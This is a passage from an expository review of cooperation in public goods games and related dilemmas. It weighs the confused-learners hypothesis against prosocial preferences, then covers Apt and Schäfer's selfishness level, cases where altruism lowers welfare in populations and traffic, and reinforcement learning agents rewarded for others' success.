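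Mischkowski and Glöckner (2016), in *Spontaneous cooperation for prosocials, but not for proselfs*, found a much higher correlation, 0.48, between slider scores and contributions. Their 743 participants each played one public goods game for money, in groups of four, and the experimenters doubled the fund. But participants completed the slider after the game, so some may have matched their answers to what they had just done. Pooling three samples that differed in average SVO and average contribution may also have raised the correlation.

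SVO could also affect contributions indirectly, through what people expect of others. Pletzer, Balliet and colleagues report in *Social Value Orientation, Expectations, and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* that a person's SVO predicts how much cooperation they expect from others. Carelessness might also explain part of the correlation between SVO and contributions. A respondent who marks the middle of every slider line scores just inside the prosocial range, and a player who picks a number near the middle of the contribution scale gives about half. Someone who pays no attention and picks the middle in both tasks will therefore look like a mildly prosocial person who cooperates.

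Many people also cooperate conditionally, which a fixed concern weight cannot explain in this game. The usual test is the strategy method, which Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr introduced in 2001. Each player states how much they would give for every possible average contribution by their groupmates, from 0 to 20. *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* (2022) cites a review in which an average of 62 per cent of participants gave more when others gave more. In *The sophistication of conditional cooperators*, Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy (2022) classified about a quarter of their participants as "strong" conditional cooperators. Researchers are still revising these types, as in *New Categories of Conditional Contribution Strategies in the Public Goods Game* (2025).

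Inequity aversion can explain this pattern, as it can in the prisoner's dilemma. It can also explain why contributions decline. Conditional cooperators start out expecting others to give a fair amount, then cut their own contributions when they discover that some give little or nothing.

Contributions could fall even without free riders. Pedrazzini, Gurtner and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring individual and organizational factors influencing cooperation in commons*, describe about half of participants as conditional cooperators and a third as purely selfish. They attribute the decline in contributions to conditional cooperators who do not fully match what others give. If four players each start by giving 10 tokens, and then give four-fifths of the others' average contribution in the previous round, each player's contribution falls to 8, then 6.4, then about 5.1.

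### The case for confused learning

Burton-Chellew and West defend a different explanation, the confused learners hypothesis. On this view, most players want to earn as much as they can but are unsure how. They start with a contribution in the middle and gradually learn from their earnings that giving costs them money. This hypothesis also predicts a generous start and a slow decline, so ordinary public goods games cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

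In 2013, Burton-Chellew and West tested whether people contribute in order to help others. They had some participants put money into a "black box" without telling them that their choices affected anyone else. These participants gave about as much as people who knew they were playing a public goods game. When the experimenters made the benefits to others clearer, contributions fell. If people were simply altruistic, contributions should have risen, although information about others' gains may also make people more competitive.

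Another approach is to tell players that their groupmates are computers, so nobody else can benefit from a contribution. Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016), in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, found the same types of player, including conditional cooperators, in games against computers. The early experiments of this kind had only 40 and 72 participants, and could compare them only with people in other studies.

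*The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* describes a much larger test at the University of Lausanne. The 845 participants completed the strategy method once with human groupmates and once with computers that contributed at random. For the computer version, they had to click a button to confirm they understood that they were playing only with the computer.

| | With people | With computers |
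|---|---|---|
| Average contribution | 34% | 30% |
| Conditional cooperators | 76% | 69% |
| Players who never gave anything | 10% | 17% |

Overall, 65 per cent of participants cooperated conditionally with both people and computers, and 9 per cent gave nothing to either. Only 7 per cent cooperated conditionally with people and gave nothing to computers, as someone who understood the game and cared about fairness would.

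#### Learning across 237 games

If players learn from their earnings, they should learn faster when those earnings depend mainly on their own choices. Burton-Chellew and West call this dependence influence, and for a group of N players they define it as

influence = (1 − MPCR) / [(1 − MPCR) + MPCR × (N − 1)]

The numerator is the largest share of their tokens that a player can lose by contributing. The denominator is that loss plus the most the player can gain from everyone else's contributions. In the four-player game above, influence is 0.6/(0.6 + 1.2), or one-third. In a large group, or with a high return, gains from other people's contributions make the loss from contributing harder to notice.

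To check that this affects learning, Burton-Chellew and West ran another black-box experiment in Oxford with 216 people. Participants knew only that a partly random mathematical function would determine their payout from the coins they put in. When the experimenters asked afterwards what the study had been about, at most five people mentioned anything social, while 57 per cent said risk, gambling or investment. The table shows contributions after 16 rounds.

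| Group size | MPCR | Influence | Final contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.4 | 43% | 15% |
| 12 | 0.4 | 12% | Just over 50% |
| 3 | 0.8 | 11% | Just over 50% |

Contributions in the high-influence group had started at 46 per cent. In the other two groups, participants on average learned nothing.

In the 237 public goods games, contributions also fell faster where influence was higher. A simple form of inequity aversion predicts no such difference, because the gap in earnings between two players depends only on how much each one gives. Burton-Chellew and West also tried models in which people respond to proportional inequality or to the benefits that giving produces, but none fitted the data as well as influence did.

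However, the comparison cannot separate learning from altruism. An altruist would weigh the cost of giving, 1 − MPCR, against the total gain to others, MPCR × (N − 1). Influence depends on the same two quantities and always rises when the cost rises relative to the gain. The games in which people can learn fastest are therefore also the ones in which giving requires the most concern for others, so either could explain a faster decline in contributions. The black-box results are better evidence for learning, because those players could not have been thinking about anyone else's gain.

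Burton-Chellew and West also looked at ten games with an MPCR above 1, in which contributing everything is best for both the player and the group. Yet the 255 participants began by giving only about 66 per cent. Neither selfishness nor altruism can explain why they held back. Confusion is a natural explanation, but inequity aversion is also possible, because a player who gives more than the others earns less than they do, even while gaining from the contribution.

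#### Separating earnings from other people's choices

In most public goods experiments, players see both what they earned and what their groupmates gave. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022) showed players these two kinds of information separately in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*. In their experiment, 616 students in Lausanne played nine rounds of the 20-token game in groups of four.

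| Information after each round | Groups | Fall per round (percentage points) | Groups with a significant decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | About 1.0 | 24% |
| Groupmates' contributions | 53 | 1.9 | 36% |
| Own earnings | 40 | 3.6 | 70% |
| Both | 40 | About 3.4 | 65% |

Contributions fell from 49 to 18 per cent among players who saw only their own earnings, and from 47 to 29 per cent among those who saw only their groupmates' contributions. In the most telling comparison, between the second and fourth rows, showing players their earnings as well as their groupmates' contributions made contributions fall about 1.5 points a round faster. Anyone who understands the rules can calculate their earnings from their groupmates' contributions, so adding the earnings should have made no difference.

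Burton-Chellew and Guérin's data do not establish their claim that seeing groupmates' contributions has a negligible effect. Contributions declined an estimated 0.9 points a round faster when players saw them than when players had no information. With only 21 groups in the no-information treatment, the true effect could range from slightly slowing the decline to speeding it up by about two points a round. The upper end of that range is larger than the estimated 1.7-point difference between seeing earnings and seeing groupmates' contributions.

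The same students played one round with computers before the main game and another afterwards. In the first round, 82 per cent gave something, and the average contribution was 41 per cent. In the second, the average was between 27 and 35 per cent, depending on the treatment, and it fell most among students who had seen their earnings. Disappointment with other people cannot easily explain why students gave less in the second round with computers.

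At the end of the experiment, Burton-Chellew and Guérin asked whether a player who wants to earn the most in a single round should base their contribution on what others give. Only 25 per cent correctly answered no. Asked about their motives, 54 per cent said they wanted to make as much money as possible and 6 per cent wanted to make more than others. Burton-Chellew and Guérin conclude that most participants were selfish. But a large minority gave other motives, with 28 per cent wanting to avoid unequal outcomes and 12 per cent wanting to help the group even at their own expense.

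### Replies and tests of understanding

Camerer (2013) gave an early reply to the confusion argument in *Experimental, cultural, and neural evidence of deliberate prosociality*, arguing that evidence from different experimental treatments, cultures and brain studies shows that people are prosocial, not mistaken. Bayer, Renner and Sausgruber (2012) had already challenged the learning explanation in *Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game*. They gave players only limited information and found that simple learning did not produce the usual decline in contributions. This need not contradict the Oxford results, where people learned to give less in only one of the three black boxes.

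*Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct challenge. In two experiments, participants received more training than usual and then played with people or with computers. They contributed significantly more when playing with people, and the mix of behaviour types also differed. Only 2.5 per cent of participants in the first experiment and 4 per cent in the second failed the researchers' test of understanding. Wang and colleagues concluded that social preferences, not confusion, play the crucial role in games between people.

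Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) soon questioned the test in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*. They point out that 74 per cent of participants in the second experiment gave the wrong answer to the question that Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West had used. That question asked whether the best contribution depends on what others give. Wang and colleagues' own question stated how much the other players had given and asked which contribution would earn the player the most. Someone who understands the game should answer both correctly.

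Estimates of confusion vary enormously with the question.

| Source | Test | Share who failed |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Best contribution when others give 30 tokens | 2.5–4% |
| Wang and colleagues, second experiment | Whether the best contribution depends on others | 74% |
| Burton-Chellew and Guérin | Whether the best contribution depends on others | 75% |
| Fosgaard, Hansen and Wengström (2017), as reported by Strømland and colleagues | A question similar to Wang and colleagues', with 2,042 people | About 40% |

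Strømland and colleagues suggest that some people wrongly think their choice can influence what others do in the same round. Wang and colleagues' test fixes the others' contributions in advance, so a player with that belief could pass it and still contribute for selfish reasons. However, a wrong answer to the older question does not prove that a player thought contributing was profitable. Some may have meant, correctly, that their earnings depend on other people.

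People probably overstate how well they understand the task. In *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation*, only 2.8 per cent of participants said that they had not fully understood it, and leaving them out did not change the results. People playing once did not give more when the return was higher, even though a higher return makes giving cheaper and more useful to others. This fits poorly with the idea of a fixed concern weight. In the prisoner's dilemma experiments by Gächter and colleagues, however, people cooperated more when there was more to gain from it.

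Fosgaard and Wengström (2024) also point out, in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, that Wang and colleagues cannot show their extra training reduced confusion because they had no comparison group with ordinary instructions. Their participants also continued to give substantial amounts to computers. Fosgaard and Wengström add that measured confusion changes when experimenters describe the choice as taking from a fund instead of giving to it. Wang and colleagues answer in *Reply to Strømland et al* that experimenters should minimize confusion rather than use it to explain cooperation.

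To reduce confusion, experimenters in Munich told 45 of 93 students that giving nothing would maximize a player's own income whatever the others did, and that the group would earn the most if everyone gave everything. Over ten rounds, these students gave an average of 7.5 of their 20 tokens, compared with 9.1 among those who received standard instructions. The difference was not statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to reliably detect a difference of less than about 3.4 tokens, so confusion may have had a moderate effect. Still, the students who were told the answer gave away more than a third of their tokens, which is difficult to explain by ignorance of the rules.

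### What giving to computers means

The two sides agree more about the basic facts than their titles suggest. In both the 845-person experiment and Wang and colleagues' study, people gave significantly more to other people than to computers, and the mix of contributor types differed between the two conditions. The data do not yet establish how large this gap is among people who understand the game. An experiment could answer that by randomly assigning both the amount of training and whether partners are people or computers, and measuring understanding with several questions.

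Even with that experiment, researchers would have to interpret the contributions to computers. In the 845-person study, participants gave computers 89 per cent as much as they gave people. If all giving to computers is a mistake, and participants make the same mistake with people, concern for others explains only the remaining 11 per cent. But Wang and colleagues suggest that people give to computers mainly because they are following social norms. If so, the comparison removes the effects of norms as well as confusion, and the gap measures only how much more people give when someone can benefit.

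Some of Burton-Chellew and Guérin's results suggest that confusion doesn't fully explain why people contribute. Of the 153 students who correctly said that the best contribution does not depend on others, 75 still gave something to the computers after the main game. They may have been following a norm or misunderstood something else. Some may also have doubted that they were playing with computers, although *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* points out that people could equally doubt that their supposedly human partners are real.

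Mischkowski and Glöckner's results also suggest a role for habit. Among people with prosocial slider scores, those who took longer to decide gave less, while among more selfish people decision time was unrelated to how much they gave. One explanation is that prosocial people contribute by default and sometimes reconsider when they think about the game. But the researchers did not control how long people took, so slow and fast deciders may have differed in other ways.

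A habit of this kind counts as a transformation if the term is used broadly enough to cover norms and choices made without thinking. In that sense, someone who automatically contributes a fair share when playing with a computer has transformed the given matrix. But if any unexplained contribution can count as a norm, the theory is again open to the charge of circularity, because no experiment with computers could count against it.

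Habitual giving to a computer does not support the narrower claim that concern for others sustains cooperation, because a concern weight has no effect when nobody else receives a payoff. People may have learned the habit because it helped others or because it earned them a good reputation, but their contributions in the laboratory cannot show which.

If people contribute because of a norm and stop when they see others break it, seeing their groupmates' low contributions should make them give less to computers. If they contribute because of a mistaken belief about earnings, information about their own earnings should have more effect. In Burton-Chellew and Guérin's experiment, contributions to computers fell least among students who had seen only their groupmates' contributions. This favours learning as an explanation for the decline, even if habit accounts for some of the giving that remains.

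Why people contribute has become a more practical question as AI agents join human groups. *Normative Equivalence in human–AI Cooperation* (2026) concludes that people in mixed groups respond to how their partners behave, not to whether they are human. Either a norm of matching others or a mistaken belief that matching others earns more would produce this behavior.

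## How much concern a game requires, and when concern does harm

The two thresholds for λ in the prisoner's dilemma apply only to two players with two choices each. Designing agents for a larger group, or for a game with many possible moves, requires a more general calculation. Apt and Schäfer proposed one that applies to a very wide range of games in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (2011). In some games, however, players who care about each other do worse than selfish ones.

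### The selfishness level

Apt and Schäfer add a fraction s of the group's total payoff to each player's own payoff. The selfishness level of a game is the smallest s at which some outcome with the highest total payoff becomes a Nash equilibrium. A level of 0 means such an outcome is already an equilibrium for selfish players.

The group's total includes the player's own payoff, so a player in the modified game puts a weight of 1 + s on their own payoff and s on everyone else's. Dividing one by the other gives the concern weight:

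λ = s / (1 + s)

A selfishness level of 1 therefore corresponds to a λ of 1/2. As s grows without limit, λ approaches 1.

To find the level, Apt and Schäfer start from a best outcome and examine every way in which one player could gain by leaving it. Each such move has an appeal factor:

appeal factor = the deviator's gain / the fall in the group's total

The s needed to keep players from leaving a best outcome equals the largest appeal factor. If a game has several best outcomes, its selfishness level is the smallest s that any of them needs. Apt and Schäfer exclude any best outcome that a player could profitably leave for another best outcome. Such a move doesn't change the total payoff, so no share of the total would deter the player.

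In the button game, a player who switches from black to red against a partner pressing black gains $1, and the pair's total falls from $2 to zero. The appeal factor is 1/2, so λ is 1/3, the threshold derived earlier. In general, if the deviator gains g and the others lose h between them, the total falls by h − g, so s = g/(h − g) and λ = g/h. The concern a game requires is therefore the deviator's gain divided by the others' loss, for the deviation where that ratio is largest.

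### Larger groups

For a public goods game with n players and a multiplier m smaller than n, Apt and Schäfer's formula is

s = (1 − m/n) / (m − 1)

In the game with four players and a multiplier of 1.6, s is (1 − 0.4)/0.6 = 1, so λ is 1/2. The payoffs confirm this. A player who gives one token loses 0.6, because 0.4 comes back, and the other three players gain 1.2 between them, so the ratio of loss to gain is 1/2. Burton-Chellew and West's measure of influence equals λ/(1 + λ).

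If the group grows and the multiplier stays at 1.6, the required λ rises towards 0.625. Raising the multiplier to 2 in a group of four lowers the required λ to 1/3. Apt and Schäfer point out that experimental economists had observed more free riding in larger groups and less when the multiplier was higher, although a higher return did not increase giving in the one-time experiment described in the previous section.

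The many-player prisoner's dilemma behaves differently. Each cooperator pays a cost c and gives a benefit b to every other player, so a larger group means a larger total benefit. The level is

s = c / [b(n − 1) − c]

and the required λ is c/[b(n − 1)]. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 2, that is 1/2 for two players and only 1/20 for eleven. Apt and Schäfer conclude that the dilemma becomes less acute as the group grows.

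That conclusion depends on how one counts concern. An agent with a λ of 1/20 towards each of ten others still gives them a combined weight of 1/2. If the designer has the agent weigh the *average* payoff of the others, the required weight is 1/2 in a group of any size. This change matters even more in the four-player public goods game, where the weight on the average would have to be 1.5, or an SVO of about 56°, so an agent programmed at 45° would give nothing.

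### Games with an infinite level

Some games, such as Apt and Schäfer's model of the commons, have no finite selfishness level. In this model, each player takes a fraction of a shared resource and gets a payoff equal to that fraction multiplied by the fraction the group leaves. The group's total payoff is highest when the players together take half the resource.

If two players take a quarter each and one then takes an extra 0.01, that player gains 0.0024 and the pair's total falls by 0.0001, so the appeal factor is 24. For an extra 0.001, the appeal factor is 249. The factor keeps growing as the extra amount shrinks, so no finite s deters every small overuse.

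Apt and Schäfer interpret an infinite selfishness level as meaning that players will not reach a best outcome however large a share of the total they receive. A designer can be more optimistic, because equal weight on both payoffs (λ = 1) makes the best outcome an equilibrium, and less concern still achieves most of the gain. Two selfish players take two-thirds of the resource and earn 0.222 between them, compared with a maximum of 0.25. With λ = 1/2, they take four-sevenths and earn 0.245, which closes about four-fifths of the gap. The selfishness level does not reflect this improvement because it is based only on exact best outcomes.

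Two standard models of business competition, Cournot (firms choose how much to produce) and Bertrand (firms choose prices), also have infinite levels. The "best" outcome in both is a cartel price, because customers are not players and only the firms' payoffs are counted. Cournot firms with moderate concern for each other would produce less and charge more, so a designer needs to ask who is missing from a group before making its members care about one another.

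### Poor equilibria that remain

A sufficient s makes one good equilibrium possible without removing the bad ones. In the traveler's dilemma, an extreme case, two players each name a whole number from 2 to 100. If the numbers match, both receive that amount. If they differ, the player who named the lower number receives that number plus 2, and the other receives it minus 2. Selfish players have a reason to undercut each other all the way down, so the only equilibrium is for both to name 2.

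The selfishness level is (bonus − 1)/2, or 1/2, so a λ of 1/3 is enough to make 100 each an equilibrium. But at that λ every other matching pair of numbers is also an equilibrium. The game goes from one bad equilibrium without concern to 99 equilibria with it, and the players still have to find the best one.

Apt and Schäfer considered a stricter measure that requires every equilibrium to be a best outcome, but decided against it because it is so often infinite. For example, suppose two players get 1 each if both choose A and nothing otherwise. Both choosing B is still an equilibrium however much they care about each other, because neither can raise either player's payoff by switching alone.

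Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, use a stricter test, under which cooperating must be best for each player whatever the others do. Players agree in advance to keep a fixed share of their own rewards and split the rest equally among the others. The researchers calculate the largest share that players can keep while still meeting this test. The resulting λ is the share a player receives of each other player's reward, divided by the share they keep of their own.

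| Game | Largest share kept | λ under the stricter test | λ from the selfishness level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3/4 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Chicken | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Stag hunt | 2/3 | 1/2 | 0 |

The prisoner's dilemma here is the button game with $2 added to every payoff. The two measures give different values for the stag hunt. Its selfishness level is 0 because mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium, but a player who fears defection needs a λ of 1/2 before cooperating becomes safe. A designer who can't control what agents expect of each other should use the higher value.

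Willis and colleagues object that Apt and Schäfer never explain where the extra payoff comes from. The objection matters for people and companies, who would have to hand over real money, but less for programmed agents, because a designer can write any weight into a reward function. Willis and colleagues also acknowledge that a player can have a reason to refuse the agreements. In their game of Chicken, a player who expects the other to cooperate anyway would earn 4 by refusing to sign and defecting, compared with 3 under the agreement.

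Neither calculation is practical in a simulated world where agents make thousands of small decisions. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) therefore estimated the requirement by experiment in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*. They trained agents to be selfish, then increased the share of reward that the agents exchanged to find where the group's total stopped improving. In one test with seven agents, the average total rose from 295 to 540 as λ increased from 1/3 to 0.4, and higher values brought no further gain.

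### When both players are too generous

Concern can also make a good outcome worse. Suppose each of two players can give the other a gift that lowers the giver's payoff by 3 and raises the receiver's by 2.

| | Second player gives | Second player keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **First player gives** | −1, −1 | −3, +2 |
| **First player keeps** | +2, −3 | 0, 0 |

Players who follow MaxOther both give, because a gift always raises the other's payoff by 2, and each ends at −1. Players who follow MaxJoint give nothing, because each gift lowers the total by 1. They end at 0, just as selfish players do. A player gives only if λ is above 1.5, so the harm comes from valuing the other's payoff considerably more than one's own.

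The generous players fail even by their own standard. Each wanted the other to do as well as possible, but because both gave, each ended up with −1 instead of the 0 they would have had if neither had given. Their effective matrix is a prisoner's dilemma in which giving takes the place of defecting.

Kelley and Thibaut noticed in 1978 that mutual generosity can go wrong. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, quote their remark that in some games, if one person acts on a prosocial transformation, "the other is better off by acting according to his own *given* outcomes". In the gift game, a player who receives a gift but doesn't give one ends at +2 instead of −1, and the pair's total is also higher, at −1 instead of −2.

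McKee and colleagues connect the remark with the very unequal rewards they found among simulated altruists, and take it to mean that two players who follow MaxOther often produce poor results for the group. The remark itself is weaker than that. It also holds in the button game, where an altruist's partner earns $2 by pressing red and only $1 by pressing black, yet mutual altruism gives the pair its highest total. Mutual altruism does harm when a gift costs the giver more than it is worth to the recipient, as in the gift game.

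### Altruists in a large population

Players who care about total welfare avoid the mistake in the gift game, but they can still do harm when mixed with selfish players. *Conditions for Altruistic Perversity in Two-Strategy Population Games* (Hill, Brown and Paarporn, 2024) studies very large populations in which everyone either cooperates or defects, and each person's payoff depends on how many others cooperate. Selfish members maximise their own payoff, while altruists choose whichever action would raise average welfare, given what everyone else is doing. Hill and colleagues call it altruistic perversity when an equilibrium with altruists has lower welfare than the best equilibrium of a wholly selfish population.

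If u is the share of people who cooperate, average welfare is

W = (R + P − S − T)u² + (S + T − 2P)u + P

Hill and colleagues prove that perversity can occur only if this curve is convex, meaning that it bends upwards like a valley. On a hill-shaped curve, altruists who follow the slope climb towards the top. The slope is also zero at the bottom of a valley, so altruists there have no reason to change their behaviour.

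The curve is a valley when R + P is greater than S + T, meaning that fear exceeds greed. In a prisoner's dilemma, concern does harm only if S + T is also less than 2P, meaning that someone who cooperates with a defector loses more than the defector gains, as happened with the gift.

In Hill and colleagues' example, the payoffs are R = 21, S = 1, T = 22 and P = 20. Cooperating with a defector lowers a player's own payoff by 19 and raises the defector's by 2, while cooperating with a cooperator lowers the player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 20. If each player independently cooperates with probability u, expected welfare per player is 18u² − 17u + 20.

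| Share cooperating | Average welfare |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20 |
| 47% (17/36) | About 16 |
| 80% | 17.9 |
| 94% (17/18) | 20 |
| 100% | 21 |

Selfish members always defect, so a wholly selfish population earns 20. If altruists make up at least 47 per cent of the population, there is an equilibrium in which exactly 47 per cent of people cooperate. Welfare is then at its lowest, about 20 per cent below that of a wholly selfish population.

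This equilibrium, at 47 per cent cooperation, is a tipping point, and a real population would be unlikely to stay there. The slope of the curve is 36u − 17. If cooperation rises to 48 per cent, the slope is positive, every altruist does more good by cooperating, and cooperation spreads to all of them. If it falls to 46 per cent, the slope is negative and the altruists stop cooperating altogether.

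But the harm does not depend on the tipping point. Hill and colleagues also list an equilibrium in which all the altruists cooperate. It is stable against small disturbances whenever altruists exceed 47 per cent of the population, but welfare stays below 20 until they exceed 94 per cent. If half the population are altruists, they earn an average of 11 each, the selfish half earn 21, and average welfare is 16. If one altruist defected alone, welfare would fall slightly, but if all the altruists defected, it would rise to 20.

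The outcome therefore depends on where the population starts. If everyone begins by defecting, the altruists keep defecting and do no harm. A designer who releases agents that cooperate from the start could push the same population into the worse outcome. Hill and colleagues add that even a wholly altruistic population can suffer from perversity. In this example, only the tipping point supports that claim, because the stable outcomes for such a population are 20 and 21.

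### Shared costs and traffic

Computer scientists often judge a game by its price of anarchy, the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. The price of stability is the same ratio for the best equilibrium. *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2011) examines how both change as players become more altruistic. When the social cost is the sum of everyone's costs, the paper's altruism level is the same as λ.

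More concern can make the worst equilibrium worse. Suppose two households split the cost of a generator that costs 10 a year, and another is available for 1. A household that switches alone cuts its own bill from 5 to 1 but raises its neighbour's from 5 to 10. Selfish households both switch and pay a total of 1. If λ is above 0.8, neither household will switch first, and they can remain stuck paying 10. Yet the selfishness level of this game is 0, because sharing the cheap generator is an equilibrium even for selfish households. More concern adds a bad equilibrium here, although in Apt and Schäfer's framework it never removes a good one.

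For cost-sharing games with n equally altruistic players, Chen and colleagues show that the price of anarchy is n/(1 − λ), which grows without limit as λ approaches 1. The effect is smaller in congestion games, where players choose among roads or machines that slow down as more people use them. The table gives results for delays that rise linearly with the number of users.

| Measure | Formula | λ = 0 | λ = 1/2 | λ = 1 |
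|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of anarchy | (5 + 4λ)/(2 + λ) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3 |
| Price of stability (upper limit) | 2/(1 + λ) | 2 | 1.33 | 1 |
| Price of anarchy when each player picks one resource from the same list | 4/(3 + λ) | 1.33 | 1.14 | 1 |

Altruists are slower to leave a bad arrangement if leaving would hurt others, so concern can make more outcomes stable, including worse ones. They are also slower to abandon a good arrangement for private gain, so the limit on how bad the best equilibrium can be falls. In the simplest congestion games, shown in the last row, even the worst equilibrium improves. A mixed group may not settle at all. *Altruism in Atomic Congestion Games* (2008) reports that altruists can remove the usual guarantee that players will reach an equilibrium in which each sticks to one choice.

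*Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Brown, 2020) considers traffic in which some drivers are selfish and others, such as well-meaning self-driving cars, take full account of the delay they cause. Brown's worst case has only three roads. The first always takes 2 minutes. The second takes time proportional to the number of cars on it, and takes 1 minute when half of the traffic uses it. The third always takes 1 minute. Half of the drivers can use only the first two roads, and the rest can use all three.

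If everyone is selfish, half of the traffic takes the second road and half takes the third, and every trip lasts 1 minute. Now suppose the drivers who can use only the first or second road are altruists. They count the delay they would cause others on the second road as well as their own travel time, so they consider it as bad as the first road, which takes 2 minutes. They may therefore take the first road to leave room for others. The selfish drivers then move from the third road to the second and save no time, and the average trip rises to 1.5 minutes. If the selfish drivers became altruists too, the average would return to 1 minute.

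Like Hill and colleagues' example, this one relies on drivers being indifferent between roads, but the harm remains when small changes in travel times remove that indifference. If the first road takes 1.9 minutes and the third takes 1.01, the harmful pattern becomes the only equilibrium, and the average trip is about 44 per cent longer than when all drivers are selfish.

Brown proves that, on networks built by joining roads end to end or side by side, altruism can do the most harm when exactly half of the traffic is altruistic. If delays rise linearly with traffic, the total delay of mixed traffic can be up to 1.5 times that of all-selfish traffic, whereas all-selfish traffic never exceeds 4/3 of the optimal total delay. If delays rise with the fourth power of traffic, mixed traffic can have up to 3 times the total delay of all-selfish traffic. A wholly altruistic population always reaches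 the optimum in this model, so the risk is in the transition, when altruistic vehicles share the road with selfish drivers.

The danger also depends on which roads each driver can use. When every driver can choose any of several parallel roads, adding altruists never makes traffic worse. Hill and Brown (2024), in *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games*, look for conditions that give the same guarantee on more complicated networks.

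## Learning agents rewarded for others' success

The calculations so far assume that the players already know the payoffs. An artificial agent usually has to learn them by trial and error, and its starting point can determine which equilibrium it reaches. Researchers have tried to improve the result by training each agent partly on the other agents' rewards.

### From payoffs to a training signal

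Engineers train such agents with reinforcement learning. At each step, the agent observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called a reward. A learning algorithm then makes the actions that led to higher rewards more likely, counting later rewards as well as immediate ones. The resulting rule for choosing actions is called the agent's policy.

When several agents learn at once, each usually treats the others as part of its environment. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) note in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* that if such learners settle into fixed choices, those choices form a Nash equilibrium, though not necessarily a good one.

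To add a social preference, a designer leaves the environment alone and changes the reward that the agent learns from:

training reward = own reward + social term

The simplest social term is λ times the others' rewards. In Kelley and Thibaut's terms, the environment's rewards are the given matrix and the training rewards are the effective matrix. Because the designer chooses the social term, experiments can directly test whether it produces cooperation and what drawbacks it has.

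Rewarding every agent for the group's total makes learning harder. In a group of five with equal earnings, four-fifths of each agent's reward would come from the other agents' earnings, which it may have done nothing to increase, so an idle agent is rewarded as much as a useful one. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) gives this as one reason for looking at other social preferences.

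### One prosocial learner in a stag hunt

Peysakhovich and Lerer began with stag hunts, where the good outcome is already an equilibrium for selfish agents but is difficult to reach. In their basic game, two agents who hunt together get 2 points each, and an agent who forages always gets 1. They varied the payoff for hunting alone, which is −2 in this example.

| | Second agent hunts | Second agent forages |
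|---|---|---|
| **First agent hunts** | 2, 2 | −2, 1 |
| **First agent forages** | 1, −2 | 1, 1 |

Suppose each agent starts with a belief about how likely the other is to hunt, chooses the best action given that belief, and updates the belief after seeing what the other did. If an agent thinks the other will hunt with probability p, its expected payoff is 2p − 2(1 − p) from hunting and 1 from foraging. A selfish agent therefore hunts only if p is at least 3/4.

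If both agents start above 3/4, both hunt, and each becomes more confident in the other. If both start below it, both forage and confidence falls. An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting points that lead to it. *Dynamic investment and coordination in teams* (2026) cites evidence that people hunt more often in games where the basin for hunting is larger.

An agent with λ = 1 faces a different matrix.

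| Effective matrix, λ = 1 | Second agent hunts | Second agent forages |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent hunts** | 4, 4 | −1, −1 |
| **First agent forages** | −1, −1 | 2, 2 |

If the agent's partner forages, hunting is still 3 points worse than foraging. But if the partner hunts, foraging is now 5 points worse than hunting, instead of 1, because concern gives the agent a reason not to leave its partner hunting alone. This lowers the required belief that the partner will hunt from 3/4 to 3/8.

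With the letters used for the prisoner's dilemma (R for hunting together, S for hunting alone, T for foraging while the other hunts, and P for foraging together), the required belief is

[(P − S) − λ(T − P)] / [(1 + λ)(R + P − S − T)]

Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that in any stag hunt this number falls as an agent becomes more prosocial. The next table applies the formula to the example, assuming that all pairs of starting beliefs are equally likely.

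| Agents with λ = 1 | Certain to end up hunting | Certain to end up foraging | Depends on how each agent learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 6% | 56% | 38% |
| One | 16% | 28% | 56% |
| Both | 39% | 14% | 47% |

Making one agent prosocial halves the share of starting points that are sure to end badly. It also helps in many undecided cases, where one agent is hunting and the other foraging. The hunter grows less confident that its partner will hunt while the forager grows more confident, and the outcome depends on who switches first. A prosocial hunter keeps hunting until it puts the chance that its partner will hunt below 3/8, which gives a selfish partner longer to learn that hunting is worthwhile.

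In Peysakhovich and Lerer's simulations of the basic game, pairs with one prosocial learner did almost as well as pairs with two, though neither kind of pair always succeeded. A designer who controls one agent and cares only about that agent's score can therefore gain by also rewarding it for its partner's success. Rewarding the agent this way does not lower its own score once both agents are hunting.

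The effect is less dependable in larger groups. In a star of five agents, where four played only with the one in the centre, making the central agent prosocial greatly increased the chance that everyone hunted. When every agent played with every other, a single prosocial agent had little influence.

Even five prosocial agents coordinated poorly in a "weak-link" game, in which each agent's effort reduces its own reward and the lowest effort in the group determines everyone's benefit. An agent that raises its effort above the others' helps nobody, so caring about the others gives it no reason to raise its effort first.

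Agents must also encounter a good outcome before they can learn to value it. In one simulated game, a stag chased the nearer of two agents, and an agent that met it alone lost points. During early random play, the chased agent usually met the stag alone and learned to avoid it. Having one prosocial learner made little difference in this game, but it helped more in a game about letting plants ripen, because random play often led agents to ripe plants, which rewarded both of them.

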